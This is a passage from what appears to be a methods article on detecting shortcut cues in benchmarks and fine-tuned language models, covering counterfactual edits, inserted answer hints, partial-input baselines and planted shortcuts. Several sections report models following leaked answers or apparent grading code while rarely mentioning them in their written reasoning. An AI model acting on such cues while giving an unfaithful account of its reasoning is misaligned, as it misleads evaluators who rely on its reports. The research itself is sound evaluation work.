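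| Reference: models fine-tuned without the correlation | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The models had learned to distinguish the two professions quite well, but the gender cue overrode what they had learned.

Replacing the opinion with "unsure" also gave 0.70 in mathematics, but the models' probabilities were then much further from the truth than when Matton and colleagues averaged over all three opinions. In the training data, each of the three opinions, including "unsure", was 19 times as common with one label as with the other, so "unsure" pushed every prediction in the same direction, which distorted the probabilities but preserved their ranking. A designer who uses "unknown" as a neutral hint should therefore check that it was equally common with every answer in training.

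Matton and colleagues also ran the tests on the models before fine-tuning. With the cue reversed, the AUROC was 0.76 for biographies but only 0.11 for mathematics. The reliance on gender therefore came mostly from fine-tuning, while the tendency to agree with a stated opinion was already present.

The method assumes that an edit changes only the cue and that the edited text resembles the training data. Adding a fixed sentence to a solution is easy, but for the biographies, the researchers had Claude Opus rewrite names and pronouns. Any other changes it made could also have affected the predictions.

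### Changing the definition or the candidates

The designer can also leave the hint alone and change the part of the input the model is supposed to use. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *ArchitectureIQ* with questions about machine learning. Each question describes a synthetic data set and several recipes for training a neural network on it, and a language model must predict which recipe will work best. They built pairs of questions with the same recipes but different data sets.

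When the same recipe won on both data sets, the models were right 81 to 95 per cent of the time. When the winning recipe differed, they were right 46 to 50 per cent of the time. A model that ignores the data and names one of the two winning recipes both times would score exactly 50 per cent on such pairs. The models changed their answer on only 6 to 23 per cent of all pairs. They were not fine-tuned for the task, but the test would work the same way on a fine-tuned model. The pairs of dictionary items with different definitions and identical candidates apply the same idea.

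Another option is to change the wrong candidates. In *Combating Short Circuit Behavior in Natural Language Reasoning*, Huang, Ren and Zhu use a crossover test, which starts from a two-option question that the model answered correctly. The test keeps the premise, unlike a partial-input baseline, and replaces the wrong option with the right answer to a different question. Both options now have whatever surface features right answers tend to have, so only the premise can show which is right. People usually find the new question easier, because the new option has nothing to do with the premise.

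In the dictionary game, the right nouns tend to be more common than the wrong ones. The designer would replace the wrong nouns with nouns that are right answers elsewhere in the game, so a model that picked the most common noun would lose its advantage.

Huang and colleagues compared nine such tests on 30 story-ending questions for each of three fine-tuned models, using the majority verdict as the standard. Converted into counts, their published distances mean that crossover disagreed with the majority on 7 or 8 of the 30 questions, while the choice-only test disagreed on 14 to 16, about as often as a coin flip would. This is weak evidence that crossover is more accurate, and weaker than the argument for it, because the standard was a vote among the tests themselves and the researchers filled in random verdicts where a test did not apply.

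### Inserting a suggested answer

A part-of-speech hint only narrows the choice. Researchers can test a stronger hint by adding an answer to the question, such as a statement that a professor believes the answer is B. They ask each question with and without the hint and count how often the model switches to B.

*Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 100 problems from each of four collections, with no hint, a correct hint or an incorrect hint. The problems had no answer options, because a list of options is already a partial hint. Correct hints helped most where the models were weak. Gemini's accuracy on logic problems rose from 41 to 82 per cent, and GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 18 to 42 per cent. Incorrect hints lowered Gemini's accuracy on difficult school mathematics from 68 to 45 per cent, but lowered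 GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME by only about three points.

GPT-4o was already wrong on 82 per cent of the AIME problems without the false suggestions, and replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. The small drop on AIME therefore doesn't mean that the model resisted the suggestions. On hard problems, the number of answers that change to the suggested one is a better measure of how often a model follows a false hint than accuracy is.

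Changes in format can distort these results as well. Marioriyad and colleagues calculated accuracy only over replies in the required format, and Gemini often broke the format on AIME. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Suggestion to Gemini on 100 AIME problems | Replies in the right format | Correct among these | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 50 | 68% |
| Correct answer, presented as restricted data | 53 | 49 | 92% |
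| Incorrect answer, attributed to a professor | 35 | 22 | 63% |

The leaked answer seems to have raised accuracy by 24 points, but the number of usable correct answers hardly changed. The false answer seems to have lowered accuracy by only about six points, although usable correct answers fell by more than half. The hint evidently affected whether Gemini gave a usable reply, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

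Reading a model's written reasoning can't replace measuring how its answers change when the hint changes. When the hint stated the correct answer, it made the models more accurate, yet the share of their replies that mentioned it was often below 10 per cent.

Anthropic's documentation for recent Claude models described such tests as less informative than before, because the models hardly used inserted hints any more. A recent replication with six kinds of hint found that all ten Claude models tested still followed hints, though the newer ones did so less often. The effect varied greatly with the kind of hint, so a test with one kind can miss a reliance on another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never adopted a user's wrong opinion, but it was far more susceptible to what looked like leaked grading code. After seeing ten worked examples in which a small black square marked the right option, it followed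 the square to a wrong option on 24 per cent of the eligible questions.

The replication also shows why the hint isn't always the cause when an answer changes. A correct hint can only change an answer that was wrong without it, and models sometimes get such questions right when asked again. The researchers asked the models these questions five times without a hint, and the models got about 41 per cent of them right at least once. A test designer can measure how often answers change on their own by asking every question twice without a hint, then subtract that rate from the rate of change with the hint.

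### Sorting items by whether the cue works

If the data already contain items on which a cue gives the wrong answer, the designer can compare the model's scores on test items where the cue works and where it doesn't, without editing any items.

Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, applied this to RoBERTa fine-tuned on only 16 examples per label. They phrased each task as a sentence with a blank, similar to those the model learned to complete in its original training. One might expect a model fine-tuned on so little data to learn fewer shortcuts.

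They then tested it on HANS, a set of pairs of sentences that share most of their words. "The president was advised by the doctor" implies "The doctor advised the president", but "The president advised the doctor" does not. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the model was right on 98.7 per cent of the pairs where the first sentence implied the second and on 7.4 per cent of the others. After fine-tuning on SNLI, the figures were 91.3 and 31.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

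The second group still contains the shared words, although Kavumba and colleagues describe its items as having no cues. The words point to the wrong answer there, so scores fall below guessing. A model that answered "implied" for every pair would score 100 per cent on the first group and 0 per cent on the second. In the dictionary game, the same distinction separates items with no hint from items with a false one. A model that relies entirely on a cue falls to the guessing baseline when the cue is absent and towards zero when it is misleading.

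For COPA, a set of questions about the more plausible cause or effect of an event, the researchers first had to find which questions contained cues. They scrambled the words within each answer option and fine-tuned RoBERTa models on the scrambled text. These models still got 78 per cent of the questions right. The researchers classed the questions that most of these models solved as having cues and the rest as having none. The model with a fill-in-the-blank format, trained on 100 normal examples, scored 88 per cent on the questions with cues and 54 per cent on those without, where guessing between the two options would score about 50 per cent.

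Two things make this comparison less clear. Scrambled options keep their vocabulary, so a model may still use real knowledge, such as that flu is a reason to cancel a party. The second group also contains only items that other RoBERTa models failed, and these are probably harder for any RoBERTa model. When Kavumba and colleagues sorted the items by whether a model could solve them from the options alone, the gap was only about five points, and under two with 32 or fewer training examples. These models evidently gained little from cues in the options by themselves.

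The same procedure gave an implausible result on MNLI. RoBERTa supposedly labelled 90.1 per cent of the pairs correctly from the hypothesis alone. The network of Poliak and colleagues reached 55.5 per cent, and the best model they listed that saw both sentences reached 80.6 per cent. If the premise was included in the input by mistake, the split would only separate easy items from hard ones. The 31-point gap the researchers report between the two groups is therefore doubtful evidence of a shortcut.

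### Reading questions with several shortcuts

A split by a fixed rule avoids the dependence on another model. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, defined three shortcuts for questions whose answer is a stretch of a passage:

- look in the first sentence
- look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question
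- pick the only name or number of the right type, such as the only date for a "when" question

BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on questions that all three rules could solve. The models were then tested on questions that only one rule could solve, and on questions that none of the rules could solve.

The models scored highest on questions where only the first-sentence rule worked, so they had mainly learned to look in the first sentence. But they also did better where one of the other rules worked than where none did, so they had learned a mixture of rules. A test for a single shortcut would have found only part of it. RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where every shortcut failed. The two have the same design and had the same fine-tuning data, so their original training must account for the difference.

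The shortcut a model uses can also change during training. On multiple-choice questions, the models at first favoured the option that shared most words with the passage and question. Later they relied more on particular words that were unusually common in right answers, such as "and" in RACE, a collection of exam questions. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that models can recognise shared words from the start but need hundreds of training steps to learn a statistical pattern specific to one data set. Testing an early version of a model may therefore reveal a different shortcut from the one the finished version uses.

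In a further experiment, the researchers varied the share of training examples on which a shortcut fails. The easier a shortcut was to learn, the fewer such examples the models needed before they scored equally well on questions where it works and questions where it fails. This surprising result may arise because models that learn a shortcut quickly also learn quickly when it fails. For the shortcuts that were harder to learn, changing the share was not enough to close the gap.

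### Planting a shortcut to check the test

If changing the hint has no effect, the model may not rely on it, or the test may be too insensitive to detect that it does. To check the test's sensitivity, the designer can fine-tune another copy of the model on data with a planted shortcut and run the same test on that copy. If the test doesn't detect the planted shortcut, it can't rule out that the original model relies on the hint.

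Zhou and colleagues planted a shortcut of this kind by adding the word "honestly" to emotional texts. They also planted subtler ones and compared BERT's accuracy on test texts with the same pattern to its accuracy on texts with the pattern reversed.

| Planted cue | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" or one of 14 similar phrases | 91.0% | 50.2% |
| A sentence naming a country or a city | 91.5% | 33.7% |
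| Formal or casual style | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 73.7% | 18.7% |
| Beer review that also discusses aroma or appearance | 78.8% | 66.4% |

The test texts named different countries and cities from the training texts, so BERT had learned the categories rather than just memorising names. Accuracy in the fourth row is low, at 73.7 per cent, even with the cue intact. A language model had rewritten those texts in the authors' styles, which may have made the emotions harder to recognise.

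The last row comes from a different task, rating how a beer feels in the mouth. Its drop of 12 points is by far the smallest in the table, and a small test could miss an effect of this size. Zhou and colleagues therefore also varied the strength of the planted cues by inserting them at 60, 80 and 100 per cent of their full frequency.

In the dictionary game, the designer could fine-tune three copies of the model on data where, when the answer is a noun, it comes first among the nouns 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. Shuffling the candidates should lower all three scores. If it visibly lowers only the third, an unchanged score for the real model rules out a very strong reliance on order but not a moderate one. A fourth copy, trained on randomly ordered candidates, should show no drop. If its score does drop, something other than the shortcut is affecting the result.

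### Making the task harder

Changing the difficulty is another way to tell whether the model knows the answer or is guessing. If the designer enlarges the pool of candidates but keeps the proportions of the four word classes, the accuracy of matched random choice falls from 40 per cent with ten candidates to 20 per cent with twenty and 10 per cent with forty. If there are ten candidates and all are nouns, the hint doesn't help and the baseline is also 10 per cent.

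| Candidates | Guesses from the hint | Knows 25%, guesses the rest | Knows 90%, guesses the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, mixed classes | 40% | 55% | 94% |
| 20, mixed classes | 20% | 40% | 92% |
| 40, mixed classes | 10% | 32.5% | 91% |
| 10, all nouns | 10% | 32.5% | 91% |

The guesser's score halves each time the pool doubles. The strong model's score hardly changes, and the mixed model's score levels off towards the 25 per cent that it can answer without guessing. These numbers all follow from the assumption behind the correction for guessing.

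Comparing the last two rows is a useful check on real models, because guessing is equally successful in both but one prompt has four times as many candidates. If a model does much worse with forty mixed words than with ten nouns, the length of the list is lowering its accuracy. A model fine-tuned only on lists of ten may also do worse on forty because its training included no lists that long, so it is best to vary the length in training.

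The test also has to be neither too easy nor too hard. If it is too easy, there is a ceiling effect. With ten mixed candidates, models that know 90 and 95 per cent of the definitions score 94 and 97 per cent, a difference that a small test can't detect. A floor effect occurs when the definitions are so obscure that no model can match them. A model that normally solves the task then scores the same as one that always guesses, so a fall to the baseline doesn't show whether a model uses a shortcut.

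### Do real models follow these curves?

Ren and colleagues tested four models on their recipe questions with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 options and fitted the same curve,

accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)/*k*,

where *k* is the number of options and *a* the share of questions on which the model is certain and right. The curve explained at least 94 per cent of the variation for each model. That is a good fit, although one of the five points is guaranteed, since every model gets a question with one option right.

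They interpret *a* as the model's real ability to judge. But their paired questions showed that models often ignored the data set. A model that always prefers one kind of recipe can be certain and right on many questions, however many options there are. The curve corrects for random guessing but not for shortcuts that still work with more options. The same would apply to a model that picks the most familiar noun in the dictionary game, if the right word is usually still the most familiar of sixteen.

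*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) reports a steeper decline. Models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error among 4 to 100 sentences. Lee and Son used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout. For each one, they drew the correct sentences at random a thousand times, either from easier sentences only or from the full range of difficulty. The table gives some of their results, corrected for chance.

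| Model | Easier, 4 options | Easier, 100 options | Full range, 4 options | Full range, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.4% | 85.6% |
| A.X 4.0 | 96.9% | 95.1% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| HyperCLOVAX Think | 98.5% | 79.8% | 90.1% | 20.4% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 99.8% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 13.1% |

If models knew some answers and guessed the rest, the corrected scores would stay the same as the list of options grew. Lee and Son conclude that tests with few options overstate what models can do, partly because they reward shortcuts such as elimination.

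But accuracy could also decline in a model that does the intended task, because a longer list gives it more chances to go wrong. Suppose a model compares the faulty sentence with each of the others, makes a mistake in 2.5 per cent of the comparisons, and must get every comparison right to answer correctly. With four options there are three comparisons, and it gets about 93 per cent of the items right. With a hundred options there are 99, and it gets about 8 per cent right. HyperCLOVAX Think scored 93 per cent with four options and 21 per cent with a hundred before correction, a smaller decline than in this example.

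With a hundred options from the full range, HyperCLOVAX Think chose one of the first ten about 63 per cent of the time, although the faulty sentence was among them in only about 10 per cent of cases. Tests with added padding suggested that prompt length was not the main cause. The model seems to have chosen by position when the comparison became too difficult. Making a test harder can therefore lead a model to use a shortcut that it does not use on the easier version.

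Extra options can also change how a model weighs the original ones. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tested two models on lists of 2 to 35 options and found that adding options shifted the balance from a given wrong answer towards the right one. As the lists grew, accuracy fell faster in one model than in the other, so no single correction for list length will suit every model.

Pooling the options of several multiple-choice questions makes a test harder without requiring new questions. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) gives the example of five questions with four options each. If the model must choose each answer from all twenty options, its chance of guessing correctly on any one question falls from 25 to 5 per cent. The study calls the resulting drop in accuracy "elimination credit", because a model can no longer succeed by ruling out three weak alternatives. A model that recognises the right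 answer loses no accuracy, as long as no other option in the pool also answers the question. But a model that occasionally makes mistakes when comparing options would also lose accuracy, so the drop is an upper limit on what elimination contributed.

### Repeated permutations

A task can also get harder while the number of possible answers stays the same. A permutation of the numbers from 1 to 30 assigns each number one number from the same range, using each exactly once. *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* (meemi and Järviniemi, 2024) includes a problem for GPT-3.5 in which 25 leads to 20 and 20 leads to 15, so two steps from 25 lead to 15. More steps make the problem harder, but there are always 30 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3 per cent of the time.

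They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 900 problems, 100 for each number of steps from two to ten. The prompt listed the whole permutation, and the model had to answer immediately, without writing out the intermediate numbers. It could solve problems of up to six steps, though its accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps increased. From seven steps on, it did no better than a trivial strategy. The model had also trained on problems of seven to ten steps, so an unfamiliar format does not explain the failure.

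Permutations suit this kind of test because they never send two numbers to the same place. In other chains, many starting points can converge, so the last few steps may be enough to find the answer. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a model that appeared to follow very long chains of relations. When the researchers replaced parts of its internal state, only changes near the end of the chain had a large effect, so the model was using only the last few steps. They then rebuilt the data so that every relation was a permutation, and those steps alone were no longer enough to determine the answer.

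A permutation can still lead back to its starting point, as when 3 leads to 7 and 7 leads to 3. To prevent this, meemi and Järviniemi kept only problems in which the loop containing the starting number was longer than the number of steps. This makes guessing easier, because the answer can't be the starting number or any number along the way. In a reply to a reader, one of the two calculated that, for permutations of six numbers, a random guess is right one time in six. Excluding the starting number raises this to one in five, and also excluding the number reached after the first step raises it to one in four.

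With 30 numbers the filter hardly matters, since excluding even ten of them raises the baseline only from 3.3 to 5 per cent. It does matter in their second experiment, which asked for the sum of two results from two separate permutations. GPT-3.5 did so badly that they reduced the permutations to six numbers. It then managed one step in each permutation almost perfectly, but not two steps in each. It had some success on problems with one step in the first permutation and two in the second. On these problems, a model that gets the first step in each permutation right and guesses the second step in the second permutation could be right a quarter of the time, so only a score above 25 per cent would show that it had worked out that step.

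The filter could even make a hard-looking problem easy. With six numbers and five steps, only loops of all six numbers remain. Five steps forward on such a loop are the same as one step back, so the model would only need to find the number that leads to the starting number. This case, which the experiment did not include, shows that a problem can take fewer steps to solve than its description states. In another of their tests, GPT-3.5 learned to add about fifty numbers without reaching an apparent limit, but managed only five operations when additions and multiplications alternated.

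The failure on two steps in each permutation is hard to interpret. A reader suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small add-on to the model, in which case more thorough training might have succeeded. The reply was that fine-tuning had clearly helped. With 50 solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 got about 60 per cent of two-step problems with six numbers right and did poorly on three steps. The fine-tuned model could solve problems with up to six steps and 30 numbers. This shows that the training had an effect, but not that the model learned all it could.

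Fine-tuning also seems to help less as problems get longer. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 worked solutions to puzzles in which the model must sort a list by swapping numbers. The improvement over the original model shrank as the puzzles required more swaps. The fine-tuned model may have learned a method that only works on short puzzles. Or it may have learned the right method but have a small chance of making a mistake at each step, so that errors become more likely as puzzles get longer, until both models solve almost none.

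## What can these comparisons not show?

Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 40 per cent in the dictionary game with ten mixed candidates. Matched random choice also scores 40 per cent, so the model may be guessing among the words that fit the hint. But a model that ignored the hint would get the same score if it knew a third of the definitions and picked any of the ten words for the rest:

1/3 + 2/3 × 1/10 = 40%.

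The score alone can't tell a model that has learned nothing about definitions from one that has learned a third of them.

### Reading the errors

The wrong answers are more informative. The table gives what each model would do on average.

| | Guesses from the hint | Knows a third, ignores the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on nouns | 25% | 40% |
| Accuracy on verbs | 33% | 40% |
| Accuracy on adjectives | 50% | 40% |
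| Accuracy on the adverb | 100% | 40% |
| Overall accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Errors with the right part of speech | 100% | 22% |

The 22 per cent comes from counting the words left over. When the model that ignores the hint guesses wrong, it has picked one of nine other words. If the answer is a noun, three of those nine are also nouns. If it is a verb, two are verbs, and if it is an adjective, one is. Weighting by how often each class comes up gives

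0.4 × 3/9 + 0.3 × 2/9 + 0.2 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 22%.

On a test of 200 items, each model would make about 120 errors. All of the first model's errors would have the right part of speech, compared with about 27 of the second model's, so even a small test is enough to tell the models apart.

The same count helps with mixtures. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the definitions, guesses from the hint on a share *h* and guesses from all ten words on the remaining share *g*. A guess from all ten words has the wrong part of speech 70 per cent of the time, and a guess from the hint never does. Therefore

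- answers with the wrong part of speech = 0.7*g*
- all errors = 0.6*h* + 0.9*g*

If the model scores 55 per cent and 14 per cent of its answers have the wrong part of speech, then *g* is 20 per cent, *h* is 45 per cent and *k* is 35 per cent. This estimate of *k* lies between the 50 and 25 per cent from the two corrections for guessing, each of which assumes that the model guesses in only one way. The new estimate still assumes that the model uses only these three strategies.

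That assumption fails if a model ignores the hint but infers the part of speech from the first words of the definition. Such a model would also score 40 per cent, and all its wrong answers would be the right part of speech. The errors therefore show that a model uses the part of speech, but not whether it comes from the hint or the definition. A false hint would distinguish the two cases, because it would lower the score of the model that follows the hint to zero and leave the other at 40 per cent.

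A model that has partly learned the definitions makes errors in the right class. For "a piece of land planted with fruit trees", it might answer "island" instead of "orchard", because both are places. A random guesser would choose "lantern" or "violin" just as often as "island". The designer can therefore check which wrong nouns the model picks. A model biased toward the word "island" would also pick it too often, but it would do so for the definition of "violin" as well.

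### A weak baseline can miss simple cues

When a hint-only model does no better than guessing, the data may still contain shortcuts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber built two data sets for which concluding otherwise would be badly wrong.

One modified dataset contains three copies of every SNLI example, each with a different label and with the premise replaced by the name of that label. A model that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than chance, because the same sentence appears with all three labels, but a model that also sees the premise can read the answer there. Training a model on the premise alone would expose this cue.

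That check also fails on the data set with code words, which uses three code words for premises (A, C and E) and three for hypotheses (B, D and F).

| Word in the premise | With B | With D | With F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implied | neutral | contradicted |
| C | contradicted | implied | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradicted | implied |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither word alone makes any label more likely.

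Real data has no planted code words, so Feng and colleagues looked for a natural equivalent in SNLI. They fine-tuned BERT on the hypothesis alone and then on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 70.1% |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | 74.6% |
| Both sentences | 88.3% |

Researchers often call the items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong "hard" and treat them as free of cues. Here these were 29.9 per cent of the test. One extra word raised accuracy by 4.5 points, which is 15 per cent of the room above the hypothesis-only score. (If the extra word also led to some new mistakes, the model solved more than 15 per cent of the hard items.)

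In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the premise describes him smiling at the camera. The word "camera" is enough for the model to choose "contradicted", probably because people who face a camera in these captions are usually smiling. Feng and colleagues count this as a cue because the word seems useless to a human reader. In another of their examples, the word "train" helps the model to conclude that a boy is playing with toys. This word is less clearly useless, because the premise mentions a toy train and a careful reader would use that as evidence. Some of the 15 per cent may therefore reflect a crude use of the premise rather than a trick.

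The same question would arise in the dictionary game if its designer added the last word of each definition to the hint-only model's input. "Trees" suggests "orchard", and a model that has learned this association has learned something about what "orchard" means. The test would still show how much of the score requires only a loose association with a single word.

Designers sometimes build a data set by discarding every item that partial-input models can solve. SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, uses wrong answers that fooled a group of such models and other simple classifiers. BERT then solved the benchmark easily when it had the full input. It may have understood the task or found cues the simpler models had missed, and the filtering gave no way to tell which.

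### A strong baseline does not show what the model does

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model uses a cue because the cue would work. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this assumption on RoBERTa in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. The model reached 70 per cent accuracy when fine-tuned on SNLI hypotheses alone, and 91 per cent when fine-tuned on both premises and hypotheses. These figures don't show whether the model trained on both uses the premise on items it could have solved without it.

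They therefore selected items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premises by hand to change the correct label. In one item, the premise is that a girl walks an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is that she is riding it in a desert, so the correct label is "contradicted". In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the same hypothesis now follows. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would still answer "contradicted".

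They edited 50 items for each of the six possible changes of label. The table shows the full model's accuracy on the new items.

| Original label | New label: implied | New label: neutral | New label: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradicted | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73 per cent. The researchers also edited 300 items from a related task, in which the model classifies a new fact as making a hypothesis more or less likely. For instance, the fact that a man in a restaurant is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. The model was right on about 75 per cent of the edited items, compared with 82 per cent on the ordinary test.

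A model that ignored the context could not achieve these scores. They are also better than they look, because people did not always agree on the new labels. One researcher edited the items and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answer. Their agreement on the SNLI items was 0.78 after correcting for chance. This corresponds to raw agreement of about 85 per cent, which is a fairer standard for the model than 100 per cent.

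When a neutral hypothesis became implied, the model was right only 42 per cent of the time, although the paper describes accuracy as consistently above 70 per cent. With 50 items, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, so this could be little better than guessing among three labels. The model plausibly did poorly here because hypotheses written to be neutral contain added details and purposes, which it still treats as signs of neutrality. The context evidently overrides this cue in most cases, but not all.

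Srikanth and Rudinger also ran the word-counting classifier on the edited items, with both sentences as input. It scored 16 per cent on SNLI and 24 per cent on the other task, so the edits probably did not introduce obvious words that give away the new label. The scores are below chance partly because the researchers chose many items that this classifier had labelled correctly before the edit.

Using the premise is necessary for the intended task, but it isn't sufficient. RoBERTa could have compared the two sentences in some shallow way, for example by looking for words with opposite meanings.

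In the dictionary game, the hint-only model scored 48 per cent and the main model 55 per cent. The definitions may account for more than this seven-point difference, because the main model may also use them to solve many of the items that the hint-only model gets right. To find out, the designer could take those items, replace each definition with that of another noun on the list, and count that noun as the right answer.

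### Success without the question can involve reasoning

Options-only tests have a further problem with strong models, which may work out the missing question from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined this in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, using twelve language models from six families and 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. Each model answered with and without seeing the question, and with and without first reasoning step by step.

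Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models were given complete questions (the paper's introduction gives 27), and in 15 when they were given only the answer options. GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC from the options alone. Giving GPT-5 Mini more time to reason made its reasoning much longer but raised its options-only scores only slightly, so the models probably weren't finding better tricks as they reasoned.

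The researchers then read 180 pieces of options-only reasoning by Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 on ARC, and sorted what they found into five strategies:

- recalling a relevant fact, for instance that living things need energy
- ruling out options that are false in themselves
- noting what the options have in common
- guessing the question and answering it
- using a superficial cue, such as choosing 1.5 because it looks the "messiest" of four numbers

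Superficial cues were only part of what the models wrote. On ARC, reasoning that used such a cue had about half the odds of reaching the right answer. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

On ARC, a model's guess at the question matched the real one 83 per cent of the time when the model then answered correctly, and 9 per cent when it answered wrongly. On MMLU, the figures were 77 and 13 per cent. This fits the idea that the models succeeded by recovering the question. But correct answers and matching guesses would be linked anyway, because a question invented to suit the right option is more likely to resemble the real one than a question invented to suit a wrong option. A model may also have remembered the question from its training data. No guess reproduced a real question word for word, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it.

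### Why written reasoning is weak evidence

All of this depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues checked this in three ways. The models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning. GPT-5 could tell from the reasoning which option a model had picked more than 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered 42 questions, for example by listing the right answer twice, the three models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

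A model that chose an answer first and made up the reasons afterwards could pass the first two checks, because its answer would stay the same and its reasons would point clearly to that answer. The third check is more demanding, but it uses alterations that are hard to overlook. Models often don't mention subtler or less welcome cues. For example, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely mentioned the leaked answers they had used. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the reasoning as "soft evidence" of how a model might have succeeded.

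A better use of written reasoning is to suggest which cue a model may be relying on, which researchers can then test by changing the options. In one example, a question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the car engine and explained that it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with another right answer that does belong in a kitchen, the model chose the glass bottle.

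The study also compared two versions of a small model, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. One was trained to give the answer directly, and the other was rewarded for reasoning that led to the right answer. When shown only the options, both did better than guessing, and the version that reasoned had no large advantage. So most of what the small model gained from the options did not depend on writing out its reasoning.

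How much this complicates a baseline depends on the task. The options of a science question usually share a topic, which can help a clever reader guess the answer. In the dictionary game, the designer draws the candidates at random, and nothing in "orchard, lantern, violin, island" shows which of them the missing definition describes. A hint-only model that scores well above 40 per cent in this game has almost certainly found a regularity in how the designer built the list.

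### Searching for cues nobody has named

A hint-only model's score doesn't show which cues the model found, and fixed rules only cover cues someone has already named. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) presents a way to search for patterns without naming them first.

The method first learns a grammar from a data set's sentences, without their labels. The grammar is a set of rules, each with a probability, for turning a symbol into words or further symbols. One symbol might produce "a man" or "two dogs", and another "is running" or "sits down". A sentence's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the ways the rules can produce it, and training adjusts the rules to make the sentences in the data as probable as possible. For pairs of sentences, a single tree of rules produces both, and each branch links a piece of one sentence to a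 piece of the other. For example, "man" may be linked with "woman", or with nothing if the second sentence leaves it out.

The program then finds the most probable tree for each example and lists every complete branch. For each branch, it measures how much its presence reveals about the label:

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ],

where *Z* is whether the branch occurs and *Y* is the label. This is mutual information, the same quantity as the 1.8 bits that the part-of-speech hint supplies about the answer. It is high for patterns that are both common and closely tied to one label. Finally, the program groups the best patterns by the symbol that produced them, which turns thousands of phrases into a short list of categories that a person can read.

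On film reviews, the list included the ratings that some reviewers write into their text, such as "8 / 10". It also showed that negative reviews mention the film's length almost three times as often as positive ones. On SNLI, one category contained pairs of opposite verbs, such as "standing" and "sitting", and 93 per cent of the training examples with such a pair had the label "contradicted". A hypothesis-only model could never find this pattern, because the pattern involves both sentences.

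Friedman and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuned models relied on the patterns. For each pattern, they separated the examples that had its usual label from those that had a different label. The table gives BERT's accuracy for some of the patterns, including two from QQP, a set of question pairs that may or may not have the same meaning.

| Pattern | Usual label | Accuracy with the usual label | Accuracy with another label |
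|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite verbs (SNLI) | contradicted | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| Opposite subjects, such as "man" and "woman" (SNLI) | contradicted | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Added adjective (SNLI) | neutral | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| More general subject, such as "person" for "man" (SNLI) | implied | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| Shared topic, such as New Year's resolutions (QQP) | same meaning | 98.4% | 56.9% |
| Deleted words (QQP) | different meaning | 85.4% | 86.8% |

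The deleted words show no gap, although the paper reports the trend for every pattern. The other gaps suggest that the model relies on the patterns, but examples that go against a pattern may just be harder. The researchers therefore also edited examples to insert a pattern where its usual label was wrong. In one, two black dogs splash on a beach, and the second sentence has them playing with a white ball. The colours describe different things, so the sentences don't contradict each other. Inserting an opposite adjective in this way misled BERT on 71 per cent of the examples it had got right, and using a more general subject misled it on 22 per cent. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers made several versions of many examples and counted an example as a failure if any version misled the model.

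The method can find only patterns that its grammar can express. It is very slow on long sentence pairs, so the researchers used only shorter ones, about 80 per cent of SNLI. In the dictionary game, it would probably find that definitions of verbs begin with "to". It would be less helpful in showing that right answers tend to be familiar words, because familiarity isn't a phrase. It might list a few of the common words separately, and the designer would have to notice what they share.

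Someone also has to decide which patterns are a problem, since replacing "standing" with "sitting" often does produce a contradiction. Friedman and colleagues leave that decision to the people who use the data.

### Committing to an answer too early

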